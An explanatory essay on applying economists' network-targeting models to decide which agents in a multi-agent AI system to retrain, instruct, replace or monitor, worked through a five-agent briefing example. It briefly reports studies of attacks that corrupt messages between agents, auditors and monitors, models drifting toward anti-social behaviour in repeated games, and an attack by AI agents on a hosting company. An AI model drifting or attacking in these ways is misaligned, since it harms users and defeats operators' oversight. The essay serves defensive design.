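# Choosing which AI agents to adjust in a network of interacting agents

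## Why adjust some agents and not others

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that pass work or messages to one another. An agent is one running AI system with its own role, inputs and outputs, though several agents may run on the same underlying model. Because each agent works on what the others send it, changing one alters what the rest do. The operator, meaning the developer or deployer who decides which agents to change, rarely has the means to change them all, so must choose. Economists have studied the same choice among people and firms for about twenty years, and their models rank the members of a network by how much changing each would affect the whole network.

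### A deployment with five agents

A hypothetical company uses five agents to write research briefings for its staff. One agent, the orchestrator, splits each question into four parts and sends one to each of four workers. Each worker looks for sources, drafts its part and sends it back. The orchestrator may return a draft with queries before merging all four into one briefing. The workers never write to each other. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in agent systems, lists centralized designs like this among the most widely used. The company runs all five agents, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "singular governance", so it has access to every one of them. It would no longer have access to every agent if a supplier's or customer's agents joined the network.

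The action that matters for safety here is how thoroughly each agent checks work before passing it on. A thorough worker opens every source it cites and compares it with the claim, while a careless one forwards whatever sounds right. The orchestrator can check the drafts again or merge them without checking. The action can be represented as a number, such as the number of claims an agent verifies per briefing. A false claim reaches the staff only if every agent on its route lets it through.

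The operator can raise that number with several kinds of adjustment. Retraining a model changes every agent that runs on it, so an operator whose four workers share one model cannot retrain just one of them without keeping a separate copy of the model. New instructions take less work and can be given to one agent at a time. The operator can also replace an agent with one built on another model, or leave the agent as it is and add a monitor that reads its output and can stop it.

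One reason not to adjust every agent as hard as possible is the computation it takes. In *MAS-Shield*, a defence against attacks on multi-agent systems, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observe that having a committee of models vet every step often takes more computation than the task itself. A single auditor takes less but is also less effective. In their preliminary test on a system with one hub, like the orchestrator here, an attack cut accuracy from about 92% to 69%, and a single auditor raised it only to 85%. Designers on a tight budget tend to drop verification altogether. In a case study in *AgentBalance* (2025), a method for designing such systems to a budget, the low-budget version was a two-agent pipeline, and only the high-budget version included agents for verification.

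Checking also delays the briefing, and the length of the delay depends on which agents check. The four workers check at the same time, so together they add only as much time as the slowest of them takes. The orchestrator has to wait for their drafts, so all of its checking time adds to the total.

Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages. A briefing takes at least eight messages, four out and four back, so about 15% of harmless briefings would stop at least once. If three monitors check every message, any one of them can stop it, and they err independently, the figure is about 38%. Wang and colleagues use this rule for their first round of checks. They accept that it will catch harmless but ambiguous messages, and use a second panel of stronger models to clear them. The operator therefore works within a budget that limits adjustment to what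 the company can afford and states a cost for each kind.

### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Testing each agent alone and fixing the ones that fail can miss serious problems. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that an AI system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally. As an illustration, they took 100 news articles, used GPT-4 to write ten factual questions about each, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite every article repeatedly in different styles. GPT-3.5 answered about 96% of the questions correctly at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was only about five points per rewrite, which a tester who looked at one rewrite might well have let pass. Those models are long out of date, and current ones would probably lose less per step.

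*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a related theorem that does not rely on any particular model. It considers agents that follow fixed rules, exchange messages and can ask a computer to run programs, some of them dangerous. It calls a system unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a dangerous program. Suppose one agent only sends the number 7, and another requests a dangerous program if it receives a 7 and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone on any input, because the sender never requests a program and the receiver never gets a 7. When they are connected, the receiver gets the 7 and requests the dangerous program, so the system is unsafe.

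So no list of approved agents can include both members of every safe pair without also including both members of an unsafe pair. A sender of 8 is safe with a receiver that reacts to 7, so both must be on the list. A sender of 7 is safe with a receiver that reacts to 8, so they must be on it too. The list then includes both the sender of 7 and the receiver that reacts to 7, which are unsafe together.

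This shows that a network of individually safe agents can be unsafe, but not that every such network is. It also doesn't rule out a stricter list that admits only agents that stay harmless whatever message they receive. Such a list would exclude many agents that would have been harmless where the operator meant to put them, and Franco and Gershenson prove that completely verifying even one agent with limited memory is intractable in the worst case.

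Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different premise, in which a forbidden capability requires two others at once and each agent holds one of them. In the briefing system, one worker might have access to staff records and another might be able to post on a public website, though neither could leak the records alone. Spera, who has a provisional patent on a method for checking such combinations, found joint requirements in 42.6% of 900 records of tool use from public benchmarks, but these are usually harmless (booking a trip needs several). The paper also proves that this failure cannot arise where every capability follows from some single other one. This matters for the economic models too, because they build a system out of links between pairs of agents and, in their usual form, add up the effects, so they are likely to miss a danger that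 exists only when two contributions combine.

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports experiments in which language models with default instructions drifted toward anti-social behaviour over repeated games with other models, and in which repeating the system prompt (an agent's standing instructions) often made the drift worse. An operator who tested each agent alone, with or without the repeated prompt, would have seen neither effect.

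Adjusting an agent can work, since the danger is gone if the operator replaces the receiver with one that ignores the number. The theorem doesn't support the conclusion, which some authors reach, that the agents themselves hardly matter. *Position* (2026), a paper on the safety and fairness of agent systems, for example, names the pattern of interaction as the primary determinant of whether such systems will be safe. Which agent to adjust depends on what the others send it and on what other routes lead to the same effect. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of multi-agent systems, notes that protecting one agent is insufficient if the same effect remains reachable another way, as when a false claim that one worker rejects turns up in another worker's draft.

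Hammond and colleagues therefore want to "focus our monitoring efforts on the most critical nodes and connections". They note that the lines most likely to bring down a power grid are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded, so size and activity alone are not enough to identify what is critical. Their discussion of networks doesn't include a procedure for ranking agents, but the economic models do.

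### The ideas behind the models

A network consists of nodes, here the agents, and links between them. A directed link from one agent to another means that the first influences the second's behaviour. Influence in the opposite direction is a separate link, which may be weaker or absent. For example, an orchestrator's queries may shape a worker far more than one worker's draft shapes the orchestrator. The briefing system has eight directed links, one each way between the orchestrator and every worker, a shape network researchers call a star.

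An agent's best response is the action that best serves its objective, given what the other agents are doing. If a worker loses time whenever the orchestrator returns a draft, its best response to a strict orchestrator is to check its drafts more. A language model doesn't have to calculate a best response for this concept to be useful to the operator, as long as the agent's checking varies in a regular way with the checking of others. An equilibrium is a state in which every agent's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no agent would change its action on its own. Equilibrium models predict the effect of an adjustment by comparing the equilibria before and after it. These predictions can be wrong. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) found that agents built on language models diverged systematically from equilibrium predictions even in a simple economic game.

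Actions are strategic complements when an agent does more as others do more, and strategic substitutes when it does less as others do more. When an orchestrator keeps returning drafts, workers may check their work more carefully (complements) or leave errors for the orchestrator to catch (substitutes).

Experiments show both patterns in a single model. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten identical agents play six group games and controlled whose past choices each agent could see. In five games, the agents moved toward the choices they saw. In the sixth, about a venue that is pleasant only when uncrowded, they moved away from them. These were twenty-round laboratory games on one small open model, and copying a move in a game differs from responding to a colleague's diligence. Still, the direction depended on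 the task in these games, so the operator cannot assume that the model alone determines it.

The direction in which linked agents shift can reverse the choice of which agent to adjust. If new instructions lead one agent to verify ten more claims per briefing, the agents linked to it might each verify one more claim, or each verify one fewer.

- If checks are complements, adjusting the orchestrator pulls up all four workers and the total rises by 14. Adjusting a worker pulls up only the orchestrator, for a total of 11.
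- If checks are substitutes, the orchestrator's ten extra claims cost four elsewhere, which leaves a gain of 6. A worker's ten extra claims cost one, which leaves 9.

To get the most checking, an operator should adjust the orchestrator in one case and a worker in the other. The agents would keep responding to each other after this first round, which would change the figures slightly but not their order.

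Centrality scores measure an agent's position in a network. The simplest, degree, counts an agent's links. Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others, and closeness measures how few steps it needs to reach all the others. Wang and colleagues add these three scores and audit the 30% of agents with the highest totals. In the briefing system, with the usual scaling, the orchestrator would get the maximum of 3 and each worker about 0.8. In tests with six workers, one of them malicious, attacks lowered accuracy by 21.4 points on average, and the method recovered 19.8 of those points. The method also includes two rounds of auditing, so this result does not test the ranking alone.

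A score of this kind doesn't account for how agents respond to each other. It ranks the orchestrator first even if the workers check less whenever the orchestrator checks more. That may be fine for intercepting a planted error, which has to pass through the orchestrator anyway. But the score can pick the wrong agent when the goal is to raise the total amount of checking, as the example shows. The centrality measures that economists use for targeting reflect the direction and strength of the responses, including indirect ones that pass through other agents.

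### Where the models come from

These models come from economics and were not built for AI. The founding paper is "Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player" (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2006). "Targeting interventions in networks" followed in 2020, and *Network Interventions* (2026), on whether to target agents or the links between them, cites both. Economists have used such models to study which offender's removal would reduce crime most, how pupils' effort depends on their friends' effort, and how firms in a market react to one another. *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) uses research and development as its example and examines what a planner should do without knowing the agents' technologies.

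The most common version assumes that agents respond in proportion to one another. According to *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026), researchers favour these models because they can solve them and use them to approximate more complicated interactions, in fields from opinion dynamics to power systems. Whether they approximate AI agents is an open question. An economist can often derive a firm's response from its costs and prices, but the operator of the briefing system would have to measure how a worker responds.

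No preprint up to October 2026 seems to fit one of these targeting models to a deployed AI system, though a company may have done so without publishing. Several studies are related, but none ranks agents by how others respond. Wang and colleagues select agents by centrality, but they calculate it from the communication diagram and test on benchmarks. *LLM Active Alignment* (2026) steers a community of language models by calculating and designing its equilibria. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) applies a game model to a real event, the July 2026 attack by AI agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and looks for changes to the environment that would work whatever the agents are like.

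The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* lists the wider problem of how individual agents' properties affect system-level safety as work the foundation would like to fund. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, invites economists into alignment research, but choosing which agents in a network to adjust is not one of its four topics.

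### The order of the decisions

An operator who wants to try the models anyway starts by describing the deployment: the agents, the action that matters, the channels between them, and the budget. The operator then measures which agents change others' behaviour, and in which direction, because the configuration file lists only which agents can write to which. The ranking is worth calculating only after these measurements, since an error in direction can put the wrong agent first. The ranking doesn't determine what to do to the agents it identifies, so the operator next chooses between retraining, new instructions, replacement and monitoring. If these options differ greatly in cost, the ranking may need to be recalculated. Before spending the budget, the operator should check for influence outside the known channels, and for tipping points, where a small further change moves the whole group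 to a different state. The last step is a trial on the system itself, compared with a simple alternative such as adjusting only the orchestrator.

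## Describing a deployment with a linear model

Once an operator has listed the agents, the channels between them and the action that matters, they can write the deployment as one equation per agent. Economists call the standard version a linear-quadratic network game. Each agent's payoff includes the square of its own action, and its best response is linear in the other agents' actions.

### The payoff and the best response

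Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2020), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, give agent i this payoff:

Uᵢ = aᵢ (bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼ aⱼ) − ½ aᵢ² + Pᵢ

The part in brackets is what the agent gains from each unit of its own action, and it depends on what the other agents do. The term ½aᵢ² is what the agent loses by acting, and it rises faster the more the agent does. Pᵢ is the effect that the other agents' actions have on agent i regardless of its own choice.

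An agent does best at the point where one more unit of action would add as much cost as gain. The gain from one more unit is bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼ aⱼ and the cost is aᵢ, so the best response is:

aᵢ = bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼ aⱼ

Pᵢ drops out, because the agent cannot change it. The remaining symbols all have a counterpart in the briefing system.

| Symbol | Name | In the briefing system |
|---|---|---|
| aᵢ | action | how many claims agent i verifies per briefing |
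| bᵢ | baseline inclination | how many it would verify if no other agent influenced it |
| gᵢⱼ | entry in the influence matrix G | how strongly agent j's checking affects agent i's |
| β | spillover strength | how many more claims an agent verifies for each extra claim verified by an agent linked to it with weight 1 |

An adjustment, such as an instruction to open every source, is a change in bᵢ. β and G appear only as a product, so doubling every link weight and halving β leaves the model unchanged. The operator can fix the scale by giving one link a weight of 1 and measuring the others against it.

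A positive β makes the actions complements and a negative β makes them substitutes. Galeotti and colleagues show how a negative β can arise among knowledge workers who share what they find. Each worker wants a certain amount of information, gathers some at a cost, and can reuse a fraction of what its neighbours gather. β is then minus half that fraction. If agents can reuse almost everything their neighbours gather, each claim that a neighbour verifies reduces an agent's own checking by almost half a claim.

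Other papers use the same letters differently. In *Games Played on Networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton (2015) write δ for −β, so a positive δ means substitutes.

### What a best response means for a trained model

The equations can apply to a language model that drafts briefings, even though it has no specified payoff and may not be maximising anything, because the equilibrium depends only on how agents respond, not why. Bramoullé and Kranton use this fact to cover a family of games, from competition between firms to pupils' study time, by solving one game with the same best responses. An operator can go further and leave out the payoff, treating the best response as a measured rule, such as how many more or fewer claims an agent verifies on average when the others verify ten more.

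Researchers already use this kind of model to study how opinions spread among language models. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) had networks of agents argue about contested topics, turned each post into a number, and fitted equations to how the numbers changed. In one equation, an agent's next opinion is a weighted sum of current opinions in its network, its own initial opinion, and a fixed opinion toward which the model drifts on that topic. The initial and fixed opinions together correspond to b. Including the fixed opinion reduced the cumulative error in the predicted mean opinion by up to 88%, so an operator should measure b for each model and task rather than assume it is constant. The comparison is limited because the equations describe opinions, not amounts of work. Their weights are also never negative and add up to one,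 so they cannot represent substitutes.

A language model may act differently when given the same input twice, so *NetworkGames* (2025) treats an agent as a stochastic policy: the signals from its neighbours determine only the probabilities of its actions. In the linear model, aᵢ is then an average over many briefings. For a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to open a source, aᵢ can be the share of cases in which the agent does it. In the 2019 slides on their paper, Galeotti, Golub and Goyal derive the same equilibrium equation for groups whose members each make a yes-or-no choice and differ in what they give up by choosing yes.

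If the model leaves out payoffs, the operator cannot choose the intervention that maximises their sum, as Galeotti and colleagues do, and needs another objective, such as the total number of claims verified. A payoff would also let the operator predict how an agent's responses change when its circumstances do, for example if the orchestrator could no longer return drafts, whereas a measured rule holds only for conditions like those in which the operator measured it.

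### Solving the five-agent star

In equilibrium all the best-response equations hold at once. Written for the whole network they become a = b + βGa, and the solution is:

a = (I − βG)⁻¹ b

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The operator would normally leave the inversion to a computer, but the briefing system is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose that β is 0.3, every b is 1, every link has weight 1, and one unit of action is ten claims. The four workers are in identical positions, so two equations are enough, with h for the orchestrator's action and w for each worker's:

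h = 1 + 0.3 × 4w = 1 + 1.2w

w = 1 + 0.3h

Putting the worker's equation into the orchestrator's gives h = 1 + 1.2 + 0.36h, so 0.64h = 2.2 and h = 3.44. Each worker's action is then 1 + 0.3 × 3.44 = 2.03, and the total is 11.56.

The orchestrator verifies about 34 claims and each worker about 20, though any of them would verify ten if nothing influenced it. The orchestrator verifies more than the workers only because of its position in the network. *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2006) proved more generally that when all baselines are equal, each agent's equilibrium action is proportional to its Katz–Bonacich centrality, a score that counts every path of influence but gives longer paths less weight.

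The paths become visible when the inverse is written as a sum:

(I − βG)⁻¹ = I + βG + β²G² + β³G³ + …

G contains the direct links, G² the two-step routes, G³ the three-step routes, and so on. Some routes return to where they began, as when a worker's checking raises the orchestrator's, which raises the worker's again. In the star, the baselines contribute 5 to the total of 11.56, direct links 2.4, two-step routes 1.8 and three-step routes 0.86. Longer routes add the remaining 1.5.

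Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, also interprets the sum as a process in time. If every agent starts at its baseline and in each round responds to what the others did in the previous round, the total rises from 5 to 7.4, then 9.2, then 10.1, and approaches 11.56. The number of rounds matters for language-model agents because many of them keep no memory from one briefing to the next. If the orchestrator and workers respond to each other only twice before the briefing goes out, the total will be about 9.2, and using the equilibrium would overestimate it by about a quarter.

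The inverse also gives the effect of an adjustment. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in agent i's action when agent j's baseline rises by one, as Bramoullé and Kranton explain. In the earlier example, the new instructions were worth ten extra claims and β was in effect 0.1 or −0.1. With all later responses included, adjusting the orchestrator adds 14.6 claims and adjusting a worker adds 11.5 if checks are complements. If checks are substitutes, adjusting the orchestrator adds 6.3 claims and adjusting a worker adds 9.4.

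### Why the influences must not be too strong

The sum over paths is finite only if the discount shrinks faster than the number of routes grows. The star has 5 routes with no steps (one for each agent), 20 with two steps and 80 with four. The number quadruples every two steps, so it grows by an average factor of 2 per step, which is the largest eigenvalue of G. Each extra step also multiplies a route's weight by β, so the contributions of longer routes shrink toward zero only if β times the largest eigenvalue is below 1. In the solved example, this product is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If β were 0.5 or more, the contributions would not shrink toward zero, and total checking would rise without limit.

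Real agents would stop at some ceiling, for instance when they have verified every claim. The formula has no ceiling, and it still returns numbers when the condition fails. With β at 0.6, it gives meaningless values of −7.7 for the orchestrator and −3.6 for each worker, so the operator should calculate the eigenvalue before trusting any result. The results are also very sensitive to β near the limit. The star's total is 22.8 at a β of 0.4 and 45.3 at 0.45, so misjudging β by 0.05 there would make the total wrong by a factor of two.

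For substitutes, the relevant eigenvalue is the lowest one, which is negative. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, showed that equilibria in a large class of network games depend on it. It tends to be further below zero when most links run between two groups of agents, because a change then passes back and forth between them. Bramoullé and Kranton compare two networks of six agents with three links each. The network whose links all run between two groups is stable only when β is above about −1/3, and the other when β is above −1/2. A star also has two groups, the orchestrator and the workers. Its lowest eigenvalue is −2, so its limit is −0.5. Galeotti and colleagues use one condition for both positive and negative β, that the spectral radius of βG (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1.

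The formula can give impossible values even when a network meets the condition. With β at −0.3, the star meets it, but the formula gives −0.31 for the orchestrator. An agent cannot verify fewer than zero claims, so in practice the orchestrator would stop checking and each worker would remain at its baseline of 1. Bramoullé and Kranton add such limits to the model and find that an agent held at a limit does not respond to small changes in its neighbours' actions, so it does not transmit the effects of those changes to other agents.

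### Who influences and who is influenced

A chain of three agents shows how easily an operator can read the inverse the wrong way round. Agent 1 influences agent 2, agent 2 influences agent 3, and there are no other links. With β at 0.5 and both links at weight 1, the inverse is:

| | Change in b₁ | Change in b₂ | Change in b₃ | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
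| Effect on agent 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Effect on agent 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Column sum | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 | |

Each row sum is an agent's equilibrium action when every baseline is 1, so it reflects how much the other agents influence that agent. Agent 3 has the largest action because it is at the end of the chain. Each column sum is the amount the total action rises when that agent's baseline rises by one, which is 1.75 for agent 1. Golub calls an agent's column sum its keyness. An operator who ranked the agents by row sums would choose agent 3, and raising its baseline by one would raise the total by only 1 because agent 3 influences no other agent.

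The mistake can come from mixing two conventions for drawing arrows. Golub and Probine et al. draw an arrow from i to j when j influences i, so it points from the reader to the writer. Diagrams of AI deployments usually have arrows pointing the way messages travel, from writer to reader. Software written for one convention will swap rows and columns when it reads a diagram that uses the other. The operator can check for this by entering a chain like the one above and seeing whether agent 1 has the most influence.

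The star with equal weights would not reveal the error, because its matrix is symmetric and its row and column sums are therefore the same. Suppose instead that the orchestrator responds to the average of the four workers' checking rather than their sum, so each worker's link to it has weight 1/4. With β at 0.3, all five agents have the same action, 1.43, so someone who watched only how much each agent checked could not tell them apart. But raising the orchestrator's baseline by one adds 2.42 to the total, while raising a worker's by one adds 1.18.

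Galeotti and colleagues assume a symmetric matrix in their main analysis and treat the general case in a supplement. Ballester and colleagues note that the equilibrium formula itself doesn't need symmetry, as long as the spectral radius condition holds. A chain always meets that condition because it has no loops, so every eigenvalue is zero.

### What the model assumes

These results depend on six assumptions, and a deployment can depart from any of them.

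1. The operator knows G, and not only the list of channels. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) separates how much one agent actually shapes another's beliefs from what the network merely lets it see.

2. Each agent has one action. A worker may become stricter about figures while becoming laxer about quotations, and a single count of verified claims would hide the change. If both matter, each needs its own equation, and so does the influence of one on the other.

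3. Agents respond in proportion to one another. The evidence for language models is mixed. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), a linear model largely matched 20 rounds of discussion for most of the models tested, but fitted Mistral Large poorly. The agents' prompt had invited them to consider their initial beliefs, as the linear model assumes they do, which may have helped the fit. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that every model it tested distorted opinions in its own way. Llama shifted them all downward, which a different b could absorb, while Claude amplified mainly the negative ones, which no single β can reproduce. Ballester and colleagues point out that the linear solution is still a first-order approximation when responses are not linear. It is therefore more reliable for small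 adjustments than for large ones.

4. There is one equilibrium. The spectral radius condition ensures this in the linear model, but stronger influences can produce several. If β is −1 and actions cannot fall below zero, the star has two. Either the orchestrator does all the checking and the workers none, or the workers do it all and the orchestrator none. The effect of an adjustment then depends on which of them the system is in.

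5. The links stay fixed. According to *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026), a group of agents with fixed influence weights would simply compute a fixed weighted average of their initial beliefs. The paper instead compares such groups to a mixture of experts, a design in which the weights depend on the question. If that is right, a G measured on financial briefings may be wrong for medical ones.

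6. The operator can adjust each agent separately, and an adjustment changes only b. Retraining a model that all four workers share raises four baselines at once, so the operator has to compare the orchestrator with the workers as a group. In the solved star, raising the orchestrator's baseline by one adds 3.44 to the total and raising one worker's adds 2.03, but raising all four workers' adds 8.13. Retraining may also change how strongly the workers respond to the orchestrator. That alters G itself, and the operator would have to measure it again.

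## Measuring who influences whom, and in which direction

An operator has to measure the influence matrix and the spillover strength, starting from the declared network, which is the list of agents and channels in the system's configuration. This list doesn't show how often agents use a channel or whether what an agent reads there changes how it acts.

The operator narrows the list of channels by running a set of ordinary briefings, reading the logs, and keeping each channel whose messages the receiver used before the briefing went out. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026), which ranks channels by how much damage a corrupted message would do, applies the same rule and gives no score to a channel that no agent uses. The sample should include hard questions as well as easy ones. If the orchestrator returns drafts only when sources conflict, a week of easy questions would make its queries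 look irrelevant. This step cannot detect influence through undeclared channels.

### Why similar behaviour does not prove influence

The same logs record how many claims each agent verified, but these counts alone don't establish who influences whom. If all five agents verify a lot on some briefings and little on others, they may be responding to one another, or they may all be responding to the question. Agents that run on the same model are especially likely to behave alike without any contact, because they have the same training and often nearly the same instructions.

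Economists call this the reflection problem, after a comparison by Charles Manski. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) describes an observer who watches a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. An observer who knows nothing about optics cannot tell, however long they watch, whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

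An orchestrator and a worker can both start checking more for three reasons. The worker may respond to how much the orchestrator checks, which Manski calls an endogenous effect. It may respond to a fixed characteristic of the orchestrator, such as the model it runs on (an exogenous effect). Or both may face the same difficult question (a correlated effect). If the operator gets the orchestrator to check more, the worker will check more in response only if there is an endogenous effect.

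More logs don't settle whether agents influence each other, because a shared difficulty can produce the same pattern. Suppose all the agents working on a briefing face the same difficulty z, and each verifies γz claims plus β times the group's average. The average is then γz/(1 − β). If the average in the logs rises by two claims for each extra point of difficulty, γ could be 2 and β zero, or γ could be 1 and β 0.5. The logs would be identical in both cases, but an adjustment to one agent would spread to the others only in the second.

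Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (published in a journal in 1993), proved this for any characteristic that is the same for everyone in a group. The paper also showed that observing behaviour alone is not enough to determine whose behaviour each member responds to, or whether anyone responds to anyone at all. This matters to an operator who doubts the declared network.

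Economists have since found partial ways round the problem. Differences between members' neighbours can help separate influence from shared causes, but according to *Weak Identification in Peer Effects Estimation* (2025), the neighbours' averages become more alike as a network gets denser. The order of events can also help, and agent logs record it exactly. *Peer effect analysis with latent processes* (2025) finds that a known order makes influence easier to identify, although shared causes remain a difficulty in small networks, and many agent systems are small. For example, two workers with parts of the same hard question will both check more because the question is hard, whichever of them finishes first.

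An operator of AI agents can run the same briefing again with one agent changed. The question, the models and everything that happened before the change stay the same, so none of them can explain a difference in what follows. Economists who study pupils or firms cannot do this. A school can assign pupils to classes at random, but it cannot teach the same class twice with one pupil altered. *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) restates Manski's conclusion as a need for variation that comes from outside the group, and a rerun supplies it. Manski expected that experiments would have to remain an important source of evidence on social influence.

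### Probing the network

A probe is a controlled test run in which the operator alters one agent or message and records the change in the others. Li and colleagues probe a channel either by removing it or by replacing its messages with filler that suits the sender's role but contains no information. The two methods can give different results. For example, if a worker checks more carefully whenever a draft comes back with a query, whatever the query says, replacing the queries with filler would change nothing, but removing them would make the worker check less.

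Neither probe shows how a worker responds when the orchestrator checks more than usual. To measure responses like this, the operator has to change one agent's behaviour, for example by instructing a worker to verify ten more claims, and then count how many more or fewer claims the others verify. The worker may not comply exactly, so the operator should divide each other agent's change by the worker's actual change. If the worker verifies six more claims and the orchestrator then verifies two more, the worker's influence on the orchestrator is 2/6, or about 0.33. In the linear model, this influence is β times the link's entry in G. It is positive if the orchestrator also verifies more claims and negative if it verifies fewer.

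The division is valid only if the instruction affects the orchestrator solely through the worker's checking. If it also makes the drafts longer, the orchestrator may be responding to their length. One precaution is to change the worker's checking in a second way, such as by allowing more searches, and see whether the ratio stays the same. Another is to avoid artificial instructions. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) reviews a method that fixes the history up to an agent's decision, samples other messages the agent might have sent, and tracks their effects.

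The operator also has to decide when to count verified claims, because later counts include indirect influence. In the solved star with β at 0.3, suppose one worker's baseline rises by ten claims. The orchestrator first responds by verifying three more. If the agents keep responding to each other until their counts settle, the orchestrator ends up 4.7 claims higher and each of the other three workers 1.4 claims higher, though no channel runs between workers. An operator who repeated this test on every worker and mistook the settled counts for direct influence would infer twelve directed links between workers that do not exist.

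If the operator has probed every agent, the settled figures can still give the direct influences. Dividing the changes each probe causes in those figures by the size of the baseline shift gives one column of the matrix M = (I − βG)⁻¹, and the direct influences are βG = I − M⁻¹. Inverting M can magnify measurement errors, so using the first response is safer where the logs record it.

A rerun can start from a saved point in the original run. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing agents' failures, repeats the recorded actions and confirms that the environment returns the same output, byte for byte, before it changes anything. Everything after the change has to be run again, because an altered action changes the history on which later decisions depend (*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, 2026). An operator who edited one message but kept the rest of the log could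 miss the effect on the system.

Because a language model's output varies from run to run, a difference between the original run and a single altered rerun is weak evidence that the change had an effect. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how servers batch and round calculations. Rerunning the unaltered version too helps separate the change's effect from this variation. *ReplayRCA* calls this a paired placebo and compares five continuations with the change to five without it.

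Five runs on each side would often be too few for the influences an operator wants to measure. Suppose the number of claims the orchestrator verifies varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of four. With five runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 claims, nearly as large as the three-claim response in the example. Reducing it to one claim takes 32 runs on each side. An operator might need fewer runs by reusing the random draws behind each word the model chose, as *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) does, so that only the prompt differs between the two versions. Reusing the draws requires control over how the model samples its output, which customers of a hosted model usually lack, and Shah considers it hard to do once the two conversations have diverged.

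Probes that change one thing at a time can also miss a shared contribution. If two workers find the same figure, the orchestrator still gets it when the operator removes only one worker's link. Both links look unimportant, although removing both would lose the figure. Shah handles joint causes with the Shapley value, which averages what each cause adds across all combinations of the others. In a simulated three-step run where failure required two particular steps to go wrong, the method gave those two 0.44 and 0.45 of the effect and the remaining step about zero. However, the simulation had a known answer, and the number of combinations doubles with each added step.

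Even probing one channel or agent at a time takes many runs. In the briefing system, removing each of the eight channels, blanking each of them, and shifting each of the five agents makes 21 altered versions, plus the unaltered one. At 32 runs each, that is 704 briefings. A network of twenty agents that all write to one another has 380 channels. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) proposes predicting from the log which events are worth a rerun, and *MACIE* (2025) overrides one agent's actions and uses a learned model to simulate how the others respond. Both approaches save computation, but the learned model could be wrong about the responses the operator wants to know. Prediction seems better suited to choosing which probes to run than to replacing them.

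### A ranking of channels built from probes

Li and colleagues tested whether probes can identify, without any record of attacks, the channels where a corrupted message would do the most damage. They built systems in eight shapes: a hub (the same shape as the briefing system's star), a chain, a ring, a hierarchy, a hybrid, a mesh in which every agent writes to every other, and two random networks. Each system had five to seven agents running on one of five open models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

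The systems worked on three kinds of task. In customer service, five agents with different roles decided on refunds, exchanges and warranty claims, and each saw only the records its role required. In software engineering, agents in five roles wrote code to a specification that all of them could read. In debate, identical agents discussed the same question.

Li and colleagues corrupted the messages on one channel at a time and counted how often the system then failed a task it normally got right. The damage varied a great deal with the shape of the network. In customer service, corrupting a channel caused a failure about 35% of the time on average in a chain and about 10% in a mesh. The damage was also uneven within each network, where the most damaging fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of the failures.

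Li and colleagues score each channel on eight features, six of which come from the network diagram. A channel scores higher if more of the shortest routes run through it, if the detour around it is long, or if there is no detour. It scores lower if the agents at its ends have many links, if the sender has many outgoing channels, or if the receiver has many incoming ones. The reasoning is that well-connected agents have more chances to compare messages. (Wang and colleagues' score for agents instead rises with the number of links.) The other two features are the removal and blanking probes, each measured by how far the system's accuracy drops on ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues rank the channels on every feature except the no-detour one, which is either 0 or 1. They then rescale the ranks from 0 to 1, reverse those that should lower the score, and take an unweighted average of all eight features.

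In the briefing system, the six diagram features combined would give all eight channels the same score. Every channel lies on the same number of shortest routes, and none has a detour. A channel from the orchestrator loses points because its sender has many outgoing channels, and a channel to the orchestrator loses the same number because its receiver has many incoming ones. The ranking of the channels would therefore depend entirely on the probes.

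Li and colleagues also tried fitting the weights to the results of attacks, but the fitted weights did no better than equal ones on network shapes left out of the fitting. They dropped three other features, including the change in the receiver's immediate reply when its incoming message is blank. Of all the features, this is the closest to an entry in the influence matrix, but at a 20% budget it added only 0.3 percentage points of coverage, whereas the blanking probe had added 19.4 to the diagram features. A message can evidently change what the next agent writes without changing the outcome, so the channels with the most influence on their receivers are not necessarily the ones where corruption does the most harm.

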